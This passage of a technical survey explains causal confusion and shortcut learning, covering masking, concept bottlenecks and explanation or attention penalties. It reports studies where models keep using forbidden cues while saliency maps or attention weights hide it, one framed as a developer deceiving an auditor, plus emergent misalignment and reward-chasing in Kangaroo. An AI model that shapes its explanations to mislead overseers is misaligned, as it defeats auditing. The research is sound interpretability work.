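Researchers have therefore looked for ways to hide the misleading part of the input and keep the rest. De Haan and colleagues find a mask by trial, with a method called *targeted interventions*. They represent the observation as *n* separate features and train one network on randomly masked versions. The network also receives a list *G* of ones and zeros that marks which features are visible. This gives them a policy for each of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible masks. They run the policies, record the total reward for each mask, and use linear regression to estimate a weight *w* for each feature. They then draw new masks with probability proportional to exp(*w* · *G*), so features that seem to raise the reward become more likely to stay visible.

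In two simple control tasks, this procedure found the correct mask within tens of runs. In Pong, a separate network first compressed each frame into 30 numbers. The chosen mask removed the added number but kept the ball and the paddles. Asking an expert to label the states where the masked policies disagreed most also worked in the simple tasks, but not in the Atari games.

The search needs features that each describe one thing. Mixing the inputs of one task by a random rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert labels. The search also detects a shortcut only if relying on that shortcut lowers the reward during the search.

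Wen and colleagues leave the input alone and remove the previous action's trace from the network's internal features. An encoder turns the observations into features *e*<sub>t</sub>, and a decoder turns these into an action. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action *a*<sub>t−1</sub>, and the encoder learns to make the adversary fail. If the adversary saw only the features, the encoder would have to erase everything related to the previous action, including what it shares with the correct next action. So the adversary also receives the correct next action *a*<sub>t</sub>. The encoder then maximises

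*H*(*a*<sub>t−1</sub> | *e*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>),

the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the features and the next action are known. It has no incentive to erase what the two actions have in common.

For Hopper, a new network trained to recover the previous action did no better with these features than with the next action alone, so the features retained little trace of the previous action. The policy became about ten times worse at predicting the expert's next action on held-out data, but its reward rose from 293 to 683. Adding an information bottleneck raised the reward to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. The full method also beat ordinary cloning in the other five tasks, but for the Humanoid it reached only 671, compared with 4,963 for the expert. The method requires developers to know in advance which cue is misleading, and Wen and colleagues report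 that it does not yet significantly improve policies that work from images.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, choose which features to mask without querying an expert or measuring a reward. They start each demonstration from a random state. Later in a run, almost all features are correlated because the same earlier events affect them, so the method looks at the start, when a cue that merely records the past should be unrelated to the randomly chosen state. It keeps a feature if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to one of the expert's next few actions, and masks the rest.

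Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with enough demonstrations, the method will not mask a feature that influences the expert, but they do not prove that it will mask every misleading one. In a task where a cart balances a pole, they added a square whose colour showed the previous action, and the method masked only the feature that encoded the square. The clone did nearly as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. With a simulated two-jointed arm, a gap in performance remained, probably because the features mixed the added cue with useful information.

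### Robot policies in 2026

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *BPP* that most of the best robot policies still avoid the problem by ignoring history. These policies can't do tasks that need memory, such as searching for an object without returning to places already searched.

Sobol Mark and colleagues tested policies that do see their history. In one simulated task, a robot enters a seven-digit password on buttons that change places each time, so it has to remember how many it has pressed. Predicting a long series of future actions at once, as many modern policies do, made the policy less prone to misleading correlations. The researchers then trained the network to output the number of buttons pressed. This made its counts more accurate on unseen expert demonstrations. On the policy's own runs, however, the counts were 18% accurate, compared with 86% without the extra training,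 and the task success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

They conclude that the main problem is coverage. Expert demonstrations contain few of the odd histories an imperfect robot produces, so even a network trained to extract the right information may fail to extract it from those histories. Their method restricts the history to a few *keyframes*. People specify which events matter, such as a button press, and a vision-language model finds the frames that show them. In real-world tests, this method achieved success rates 70% higher than the best alternative.

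An agent that ignores history can still be misled by cues in the current image. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot fast-food packing task in which every training episode began with two burgers on the table and the operator always packed one of them first. When the researchers varied the task, the policies lost track of which steps were complete. They had apparently learned to judge progress by how the scene looked.

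Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found a case where hiding one input makes a large difference. They add a small network that corrects the actions of a large, frozen robot model. The small network learns from moments when a human operator takes over. If the large model proposes action *b* and the operator chooses *h*, the small network has to output *h* − *b*. If the small network sees *b*, it can produce the "−*b*" part by copying its input, which leaves it to learn *h*, the operator's whole action, instead of a small correction.

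In simulated trials of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a small network that received *b* lowered the success rate to 40.0%, while adding one that did not receive *b* raised it to 95.0%. The mask is incomplete because the small network still receives the size of the proposed movement and the camera images from which the large model computed *b*. With enough capacity and data, it could in principle reconstruct much of *b*. Hiding *b* therefore probably helps by making the shortcut hard to learn, without ruling it out. Guo and colleagues regard causal confusion in general as a continuing risk in imitation learning that remains unsolved.

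### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of dependence without an expert to imitate. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The program moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore do well by watching that paddle instead of the ball, and the researchers found that their agents did this. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle easier to follow.

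Saliency maps did not reveal the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent playing properly. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but a saliency map cannot show whether an agent uses the paddle to aim past the opponent or to guess where the ball is.

The researchers tested the agents on two altered versions of Pong. In *NoEnemy*, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. In *LazyEnemy*, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. On ordinary Pong, the standard deep-learning agent averaged 16.4 points, compared with 14.6 for a human and −20.7 for random play. On NoEnemy, its score fell to about the level of random play.

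LazyEnemy is a better test than NoEnemy of what the agent relies on. An agent might fail on NoEnemy just because a screen with one paddle looks unfamiliar, whereas LazyEnemy keeps the opponent's paddle visible and changes only its relationship to the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain that the opponent's paddle stays at the same height while the ball travels towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball, but they report that the change lowers the agents' scores too.

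### An agent that decides from named concepts

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut by building an agent whose decisions a person can read. A *concept bottleneck* model converts its input into named quantities, called concepts, and decides from those alone. Their agent, a SCoBot, applies this idea in several steps.

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position, size and colour. In the experiments, this information came from the game's memory.
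2. Fixed functions compute relations, such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these concepts.
4. An algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions.

In the Pong example, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This agent also fell to random play on NoEnemy, so an agent with readable concepts is just as capable of learning a shortcut. However, a person can find the shortcut and delete the concept it relies on.

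The paper describes how a user could prune only the distance between the paddles, but in the experiment the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects entirely. This is much safer, because if they had removed only the distance, the network could still have received the opponent's height and computed the distance itself. Their other tests support this. When they removed all the relations but kept the object properties, the neural-network agents did significantly worse in only one of nine games, while the decision trees, which cannot easily recompute relations, did worse in six.

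| Agent | Score on ordinary Pong | Result on NoEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deep-learning agent | 16.4 | about random |
| SCoBot without pruning | 17.2 | about random |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 | able to play |

Pruning did not hurt performance on the ordinary game, where the pruned agent won by returning steep shots that the opponent had trouble catching. The paper charts the scores on the altered versions without giving exact figures. Even so, masking guarantees that the stationary paddle in LazyEnemy can affect the pruned agent's actions only by changing where the ball goes, because the agent's input excludes the opponent.

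The pruned agent's input still contains nearly all the information about the opponent's height, because the ball's height reveals it. The mask works well because this proxy, the ball's height, is the feature the designers wanted the agent to use. In the three-cue example, the best remaining proxy was another shortcut.

Delfosse and colleagues also found a remedy that did not require masking. They gave agents an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball, and observed that these agents did not rely on the opponent. Koch and colleagues similarly shifted agents' behaviour in CoinRun by moving the coin, which changed what earned a reward without hiding anything.

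In other games, a bottleneck can remove information the agent needs. The SCoBot's list of objects, for instance, does not describe the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. Working with objects also does not remove shortcuts in general. Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent on about thirty variations, mostly simplifications, of 17 Atari games. Every kind lost performance, though SCoBots lost the least, about 20% overall. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) trained standard agents on 15 rebuilt Atari games and found that they still generally did worse on modified versions.

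### A new goal or a new cue

In their SCoBots paper, Delfosse and colleagues treat the Pong failure as goal misalignment, their term for goal misgeneralisation. Blüml and colleagues describe the agent as using the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's position. Pruning gave the agent a new goal if its original goal was to stay level with the opponent, but only a new cue if its goal was already to return the ball.

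The two altered games do not show whether the agent pursues alignment with the opponent or uses the opponent to find the ball. On NoEnemy, an agent that pursues alignment has nothing to align with, and an agent that relies on the opponent cannot find the ball. On LazyEnemy, both would move level with the stationary paddle and miss. The CoinRun agent was easier to interpret because it still moved competently, but to somewhere other than the coin.

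Measuring how closely the agent follows a stationary paddle would show whether it can still align with the paddle. It would not show that alignment is the agent's goal, since an agent with no other way of finding the ball would behave identically. A more informative test would use an agent that had also learned to find the ball without the opponent, and then change the game so that aligning with the paddle loses points. Without such a test, the safer conclusion is that pruning changed the cue the agent uses. Both agents win at ordinary Pong, and the evidence shows only that they rely on different objects to do so.

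Kangaroo, another game in the SCoBot experiments, is a clearer example of a changed goal. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The standard agents and the unguided SCoBots scored well without completing the level. Delfosse and colleagues then added a reward for progress towards the joey, and the guided SCoBots completed it. The researchers had also pruned some of these agents' concepts, but the added reward more likely caused the change, because it directly reinforced the new behaviour.

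### Information that leaks through a concept bottleneck

Deleting a concept removes a cue only if the remaining concepts do not encode it. When training can adjust the network that computes the concepts, their values may come to encode information that their names do not suggest, which is called *leakage*.

Suppose a model from the three-cue example has a bottleneck with one concept, the intended feature, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The network that computes this number still sees the whole image. It could learn to output these values:

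| Intended feature | Shortcut points to class A | Shortcut points to class B |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Absent | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The concept's value rounds to the correct whole number in every case, so a check of its accuracy would find no errors. But the next stage can assign 0.9 and 0.4 to class A, and 0.6 and 0.1 to class B. It then follows the shortcut perfectly, with 100% accuracy in training and 50% at test, just as it would without the bottleneck.

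Rounding the number before passing it on would close this channel and give 90% accuracy in both cases. That works here because the single concept is always correct. A model with many concepts could still encode the shortcut in the pattern of its mistakes, or in concepts that nobody checks.

The SCoBots in these experiments avoid this kind of leakage because the game's reward never adjusts the object extractor. Delfosse and colleagues also left out the extra channel that lets unnamed information bypass the concepts in some other concept-based agents. They suggest, however, that future work could use the reward to help learn the object representations, which could allow leakage. Small changes in the ball's reported position might then encode the opponent's height, even for an agent with no concept for the opponent.

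## Penalising a model for using the wrong parts of the input

Deleting a cue can be impractical if it overlaps with something the model needs, or if the people marking it are unsure where it ends. An explanation penalty leaves the cue in the input but increases the training loss when the model responds to it. Nearly all the experiments with such penalties use classifiers, so they test which cues a model relies on, not which goals an agent pursues.

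### The loss function

Ross and colleagues give each training example *n* an annotation mask *A*. The entry *A*<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if an annotator considers input value *d* irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

*L* = −Σ<sub>n,k</sub> *y*<sub>nk</sub> log *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub> + *λ*<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>n,d</sub> (*A*<sub>nd</sub> ∂/∂*x*<sub>nd</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> log *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub>)² + *λ*<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> *θ*<sub>i</sub>².

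The first term is the usual prediction loss, where *y*<sub>nk</sub> is 1 if *k* is the right class and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub> is the probability the model gives to class *k*. The second term is the explanation penalty. It takes the input gradient of the summed log probabilities of all the classes and squares the gradient's entries at the forbidden positions. The third term discourages large parameters *θ*, which makes the model smoother in general.

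The weight *λ*<sub>1</sub> balances the penalty against the prediction loss. Choosing it by accuracy on held-out data would favour a model that uses the shortcut, as in the three-cue example, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*<sub>1</sub> until the first two terms are about equal. In their test, being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy, but a much larger weight made the prediction loss negligible and reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

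The penalty shrinks the gradients in forbidden regions. Ross and colleagues decided against enlarging the gradients in permitted regions instead, because a model far from its decision boundary should often have small gradients even for relevant inputs, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

The method uses a soft penalty instead of deletion because annotations can be imprecise. If a mask covers part of a skin lesion by mistake, deletion removes that evidence, whereas a penalised model can still use it if it improves predictions enough. But the model can also keep using a real shortcut if it helps enough, so a soft penalty, unlike masking the input, doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore the shortcut.

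### A model with two inputs

Take a logistic model with an intended feature *x*<sub>1</sub> and a shortcut *x*<sub>2</sub>, each equal to 1 or −1. It gives class 1 the probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>)).

With two classes, the summed log probability is log *p* + log(1 − *p*), and its gradient with respect to the shortcut is *w*<sub>2</sub>(1 − 2*p*). The table compares two models on a class 1 example where both inputs are 1, and leaves out the small third term of the loss.

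| | Weights 1 and 2 | Weights 3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 1 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Prediction loss | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Gradient for the shortcut | −1.81 | 0 |
| Squared gradient | 3.28 | 0 |
| Total loss with *λ*<sub>1</sub> = 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Probability of class 1 if the shortcut flips | 0.269 | 0.953 |

If the two inputs always agree in training, these models have the same prediction loss. The penalty favours the second, which still gives the right answer when the shortcut flips.

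The example also shows why it matters which gradient the penalty uses. For the first model, the gradient of the probability *p* is only 0.09, because the model is already confident. Its square is about 400 times smaller than the 3.28 in the table, even though flipping the shortcut reverses the model's answer. Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked best in practice. With two classes, however, the gradient of their sum is *w*<sub>2</sub>(1 − 2*p*), which is zero when *p* is one half, so the penalty vanishes on any example where the model is exactly undecided.

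### Switching between two valid rules

The toy images mentioned earlier are 5 × 5 pixels in four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels are all the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row are all different. In class 2, neither is true.

When training penalised the model for using the corners, the switch from the corner rule to the top-row rule was gradual. Ross and colleagues varied the penalty's weight and the number of annotated images, and measured what share of the largest gradients fell in each region. Over a wide range of settings, the model used a mix of the two rules. A penalty that visibly reduces a cue's importance may therefore leave the model partly reliant on it. The evidence for the switch comes from the gradients rather than from accuracy, because both rules also held in the test images.

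Switching rules took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset. When every training batch included annotated images, 50 were enough.

The corner rule may be easier to learn because the corners can match in only four ways, while three pixels can have different colours in 24 ways. When the mask penalised the use of everything except the corners, the model reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. Penalising the use of the corners lowered accuracy until the model had enough data to learn the harder rule.

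### Decoy MNIST

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues tested behaviour directly using MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Their network normally classified 96% of the test images correctly. They added a 4 × 4 grey swatch in a random corner of each image. The swatch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. With the swatches added, training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%.

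Penalising gradients in the swatches restored test accuracy to the level the same network reached on ordinary MNIST. The test images still contained swatches with misleading shades, so the model must have largely stopped relying on them.

The result was similar for a table that combined measurements of iris flowers and breast tumours. Removing the iris measurements from the test data lowered a standard model's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but hardly affected a model trained with a penalty for using them.

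These 2017 results showed that the idea could work, but the conditions were favourable. The networks had only two hidden layers, and the researchers could mask the shortcuts exactly because they had planted them.

### Listing the substitute rules

The same penalty can help to find rules that nobody has thought of. Ross and colleagues call this procedure *find-another-explanation*.

1. Train a model without a mask.
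2. For each example, mark the input values whose gradients are at least some fraction, often 0.67, of the largest one.
3. Forbid the marked values and train a new model.
4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the mask and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

This produces a series of models that classify the training data in different ways. An expert can inspect them and choose one, and the length of the series roughly indicates how many substitute rules the data contain. A developer would want to see this series before deciding what to mask.

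On the toy images, the first two models learned the two known rules. The third, penalised for using either, did no better than guessing, and its explanations were noisy. One would expect this if no third rule exists, but Ross and colleagues had also raised the penalty's weight from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and they warn that this may make the low accuracy misleading. They consider it more informative that the explanations stopped changing.

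On Decoy MNIST, the second model recovered normal accuracy without anyone marking the swatches, but by the last round the models were using some swatches again. On a set of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the influential words changed from round to round and test accuracy was unstable. The procedure can produce alternative models, but a person still has to identify the right one.

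In a roundup of papers on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Quintin proposes a related test of saliency methods. Developers would penalise a model for using any feature that could help with a task, and raise the penalty until the saliency map showed almost no importance for any of them. Any accuracy above chance would then come from information that the map failed to show. The third round on the toy images comes close to this test.

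### Why a zero gradient is not enough

A gradient describes only the effect of a slight change. Suppose that a cue is always 0 or 1 in the training data. A network could choose one class for all values below 0.5 and the other for all values above it, with a flat output on either side. Its gradient with respect to the cue, and therefore the penalty, would be zero at every training example, even though its choice would depend entirely on the cue.

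In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found a milder version of this in a small network that classified points on a plane. The vertical coordinate was irrelevant, so the boundary between the classes should have been a vertical line. With the gradient penalty, the boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved elsewhere. Adding a strong penalty on the size of the parameters straightened it. They also proved, for one family of regression models, that a function with zero gradients at the training points can still depend on the forbidden feature unless it is very smooth.

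Smoothing can also weaken the model's response to relevant features. Heo and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on photographs of skin lesions, where about half of the benign lesions appear with a coloured patch and none of the cancerous ones do. The penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. This loss would matter in a clinic whatever its cause, but some of it may come from removing the shortcut, since a model that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer will catch more cancers.

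Smoothing also makes successes harder to interpret. *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*, one of the papers Quintin discusses, studies models that answer questions about pictures. Training these models to use the image regions that people consider relevant improved their accuracy, but training them to use random regions helped about as much. A penalty experiment therefore needs a control with random masks, to separate the effect of the annotations from that of extra regularisation.

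Heo and colleagues instead change the forbidden pixels during training and require the model to give the right answer even under the worst change a search can find. They tested this on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image. Standard training scored 15.1%, the gradient penalty 72.5%, the search method 67.6%, and the two methods together 96.9%. The search method alone is less effective when the forbidden region is large, because no search can cover all the possible changes.

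Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, combine the two ideas in a single term. They penalise the largest forbidden gradient within a set distance of each training example, varying only the forbidden features. In the step example above, this would expose the cue if the distance were at least 0.5. Finding the true maximum is impractical for large networks, so they estimate it by random sampling, by a gradient-based search, or by calculating an upper bound.

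The table gives accuracy on the group of test examples where each model did worst. The last column shows the best of the three versions for each task.

| Task | Standard training | 2017 penalty | Ghitu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| Skin lesions | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% |
| Film reviews | 0.1% | 64.7% | 83.0% |

For the film reviews, they added "spielberg" to the start of every positive training review and "jonah" to every negative one, then fine-tuned the language model BERT on them. The results on this task varied widely between runs. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on ordinary photographs. The new penalty considerably increased the network's sensitivity to the relevant regions relative to the irrelevant ones, with no loss of accuracy. The 2017 penalty had a much smaller effect and lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5%.

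All of these methods need someone to mark which parts of the input are forbidden. Ghitu and colleagues found that their method still worked when only 20% of the training examples had masks. Masks drawn too large did the most damage, because they also suppressed relevant features. They acknowledged that penalising some shortcuts can make a model rely more on others, so the method depends on finding and masking every shortcut.

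### Penalising other kinds of explanation

A mask over pixels cannot separate two cues that occupy the same pixels. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this by giving each MNIST digit its own colour in training and inverting the colours in the test images. A standard network scored 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it identified digits by their colour. A network trained with the 2017 penalty also scored 0.2%.

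Their own method penalises a different explanation, *contextual decomposition*, which works forward through the network and splits the output into the contribution of a chosen group of inputs and that of everything else. It can score single inputs as well as groups, so the researchers could penalise the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. This raised test accuracy to 31.0%, so the network evidently still relied heavily on colour. Converting the images to grey would have solved the task.

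Rieger and colleagues measured how well each model ranked cancers above benign lesions in skin photographs without patches, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The standard model scored 0.87, the model trained with the 2017 penalty scored 0.75, and the one trained with the contextual decomposition penalty scored 0.89. Memory limits kept them from tuning the 2017 penalty thoroughly, so the comparison may be unfair to it. A model trained without the patched images scored 0.88, and this method is much simpler than using a penalty.

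Rieger and colleagues also report a case where increasing a feature's importance worked better than hiding it. They trained models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the standard model wrongly labelled 47% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants as high-risk. Hiding race barely changed these rates (44% and 23%), because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. Training the model to give race more importance lowered the rates to 39% and 20%, with about the same overall accuracy.

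*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo) presents a method with a similar name but a different purpose. During training, the method masks the features with the smallest gradients and requires the model's output to stay the same. This produces cleaner saliency maps and needs no annotations. But a shortcut that the model relies on will usually have large gradients, so the method would leave it in place and might strengthen the model's reliance on it.

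### Correcting a model through its explanations

Annotating a whole dataset in advance takes a lot of work, and people may not know what to forbid until they have seen a model go wrong. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, therefore put a person in the training loop. The model selects an example, predicts its label and shows an explanation. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant part, and training continues with the correction.

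The correction can be a gradient penalty or a set of *counterexamples*, which are copies of the image with the same label but with the marked part randomised. Schramowski and colleagues compared the two on pictures of clothing with a decoy like that in Decoy MNIST, using a simulated person who never made mistakes. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per image, and 85% with either three counterexamples or the penalty. Counterexamples also work for models without gradients, but someone has to decide how to randomise the marked part.

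They then used the loop on a real problem, diagnosing a leaf disease in sugar beet from images that record many wavelengths of light. The original network was 99% accurate, which made the researchers suspicious, and its explanations showed that it was using the gel under the leaf samples. To correct this, they penalised gradients in the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the input. When they replaced the background with the average colour of the images, the original network's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, while the corrected network scored 82%. On the original images, the corrected network was only four percentage points less accurate than the original.

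On ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves, the correction did not fully remove the network's use of the background. A shortcut can also go uncorrected because a person can only correct what the explanation shows. A network like the one in the step example could rely on a cue that never appears on its saliency map.

### Better explanations with little change in behaviour

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, directly tested whether penalties change a model's behaviour or mainly its explanations. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds, with one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence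 of small pieces.

One of their methods penalises any importance the saliency map assigns outside the clothing, and another rewards a map that matches the clothing's outline. A third method instead adds training images that show the clothing on a blank background. The researchers measured accuracy on images where the shortcut was random, and the share of the saliency map's total importance that fell on the clothing.

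| Type of method | Largest average gain in accuracy | Effect on explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the saliency map | 1.6 points | up to 14 points more importance on the clothing |
| Training on the clothing alone | 4.8 points | modest improvement |

The saliency methods therefore made the explanations look much better but changed the models' behaviour little. Explanations based on gradients, the kind used in training, improved most. The improvement was weaker and less consistent for methods that cover parts of the image and measure the effect on the output.

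Training on the clothing alone worked best against the patch and the strongly matched backgrounds, because a blank background removes both. It was less effective against the tint, which also covers the clothing. Rieger and colleagues had the same difficulty with coloured digits.

On images with a strongly predictive patch, one combination of methods improved accuracy, reduced reliance on the patch and moved the saliency maps towards the clothing. But the maps became worse at identifying the pixels that affected the model's predictions. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the model's behaviour had. A developer who looked only at the maps would therefore have overestimated the change in behaviour.

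These findings are compatible with the recovery on Decoy MNIST because the penalties differ. Ross and colleagues penalised the absolute size of the forbidden gradients, while Dembinsky and colleagues penalised those gradients' share of the total, which a model can reduce by increasing its gradients elsewhere. The latter penalty was also sometimes up to 100 times smaller than the prediction loss, although Dembinsky and colleagues report that stronger settings added little. The 2026 results are still the better guide to what developers should expect, because they cover several kinds of shortcut and larger networks. The tests also slightly favoured the penalties, because the researchers chose each method's weight by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts, and developers often lack such images.

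### Language models

The same idea applies to text, with tokens (words or word fragments) in place of pixels. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) adds a penalty on the squared importance scores of tokens flagged as misleading, to help a classifier trained on one kind of review work better on another. An optional second term trains the model to represent an altered version of the text the same way as the original. The penalty without this term gave the best results on the hardest transfers between domains.

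For large generative models, researchers have mostly used importance scores to decide what to remove, without penalising the scores. *TAME* (2026) studies *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on narrow bad examples, such as harmful advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The highest-scoring tokens were mostly words that made the advice sound too certain, such as "completely", "safe" and "just", rather than medical terms. Masking the top 40% of tokens by score reduced the rate of misaligned answers 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while masking the same number of random tokens did not reduce it.

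The random control makes this good evidence that the scores identified something that mattered. However, the method removes tokens instead of training the model to produce better scores, so it resembles Dembinsky and colleagues' blank backgrounds more than their saliency penalties. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which traces language models' errors to particular input tokens, still lists using such scores in alignment training as future work.

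## Training a model's attention away from a cue

Many networks compute attention weights while producing an output, so developers can penalise these weights without first calculating a saliency map. However, pushing the weight on a forbidden word to zero may not stop the model from using that word, because the weights are not necessarily a record of which words or image regions the model uses, even though they look like one.

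### What an attention weight leaves out

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers. Its layers contain attention heads. Each head builds a new vector for position *i* from the vectors *x* at all the positions *j*:

*y*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *α*<sub>ij</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>).

The attention weights *α* add up to 1, and *f* is a transformation that the head learns. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a word's contribution is its weight times its transformed vector, so the vector's length matters as much as the weight. They found that BERT gives large weights to the marker separating two passages, but the marker contributes little because its transformed vectors are short. BERT also shortens the vectors of very common words, which can't be seen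 from the weights alone.

The vectors also mix information from different words after the first layer, so *x*<sub>j</sub> no longer describes word *j* alone. When a model reads "She practises medicine", the vector for "practises" in later layers may also encode that the subject is a woman. The model could then give "She" no weight in its last layer and still use the subject's gender.

### The penalty for a short sentence

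Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tested whether a penalty on attention removes reliance. They wanted to know if a dishonest developer could mislead an auditor, but an honest developer who wanted a model to ignore certain words could use the same formula. It adds to the training loss the term

*R* = −*λ* log(1 − Σ<sub>i</sub> *α*<sub>i</sub>*m*<sub>i</sub>),

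where *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if word *i* is forbidden and 0 otherwise, and *λ* sets the strength. The expression in brackets is the total weight on the permitted words.

In an invented example, a model reads "She practises medicine in Memphis" with attention weights of 0.50, 0.10, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.10, and "She" is forbidden. With *λ* = 1, the penalty is −log(0.50) = 0.693. Training can reduce the penalty to almost nothing without changing what "She" contributes.

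| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "She" | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Length of its transformed vector | 2 | 100 |
| Contribution (weight × length) | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty | 0.693 | 0.010 |

The total weight on the other words roughly doubles, from 0.50 to 0.99, but the model can cancel this by halving the length of their vectors.

For models with many attention heads, Pruthi and colleagues penalised either the average forbidden attention across heads or the forbidden attention of the head that had the most. The second penalty is meant for cases where an auditor inspects the heads one by one.

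### What the control comparison proves

The table shows their results for BERT with the second version and *λ* = 1. "Attention" is the largest share of its weight that any head placed on forbidden words. The control is a model trained on texts with those words deleted or anonymised.

| Task | Control accuracy | No penalty: accuracy (attention) | Penalty: accuracy (attention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender identification | 72.8% | 100% (99.7%) | 99.8% (under 0.0001%) |
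| Film reviews | 50.4% | 90.8% (96.2%) | 90.2% (under 0.001%) |
| Occupation | 95.0% | 97.2% (99.7%) | 97.4% (under 0.001%) |
| Reference letters | 68.2% | 74.7% (28.9%) | 75.9% (under 0.01%) |

For a gender identification task, the researchers labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female based only on their pronouns, then penalised a model for attending to those pronouns. A model that ignored the pronouns could do no better than the best possible model that never received them. The penalised model scored 27 points higher than the control, which never received the pronouns, so information from them must still have reached the penalised model's output.

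This argument holds only if 72.8% is close to the best any model could do without pronouns, which is hard to establish for real biographies. The film reviews avoid this problem. Each input was a review plus an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the review was forbidden. The Wikipedia sentence gave no clue to whether the review was positive, so a model that ignored the review could only guess, but the penalised model was right 90.2% of the time.

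The researchers compared the models produced after each pass through the training data and chose one that had lost little accuracy and had the least forbidden attention, so the comparison does not show that every penalised model will behave like this. It does show that such models exist and are easy to find, which is enough to prove that a model can give a cue little attention and still use it. Developers who keep only their accurate models would select in a similar way. Smaller models did worse on the film reviews. The accuracy of one that applied attention directly to the word vectors fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, so it had apparently stopped using the reviews, but it could no longer do the task either.

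To trace how the information got through, Pruthi and colleagues also set the weights on gender words to exactly zero after training. The accuracy of the small model just described fell from 99% to about 50%, so it had still been using those words directly. Their vectors had grown much longer during training, as in the invented example. A recurrent network, which passes information along the sentence before applying attention, still classified over 99% of biographies correctly, so the neighbouring words must have carried the information. In BERT, the researchers had blocked all exchange between forbidden and permitted words, so the marker that BERT uses for classification must have collected the information from the forbidden words themselves.

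### Surgeons, physicians and three human judges

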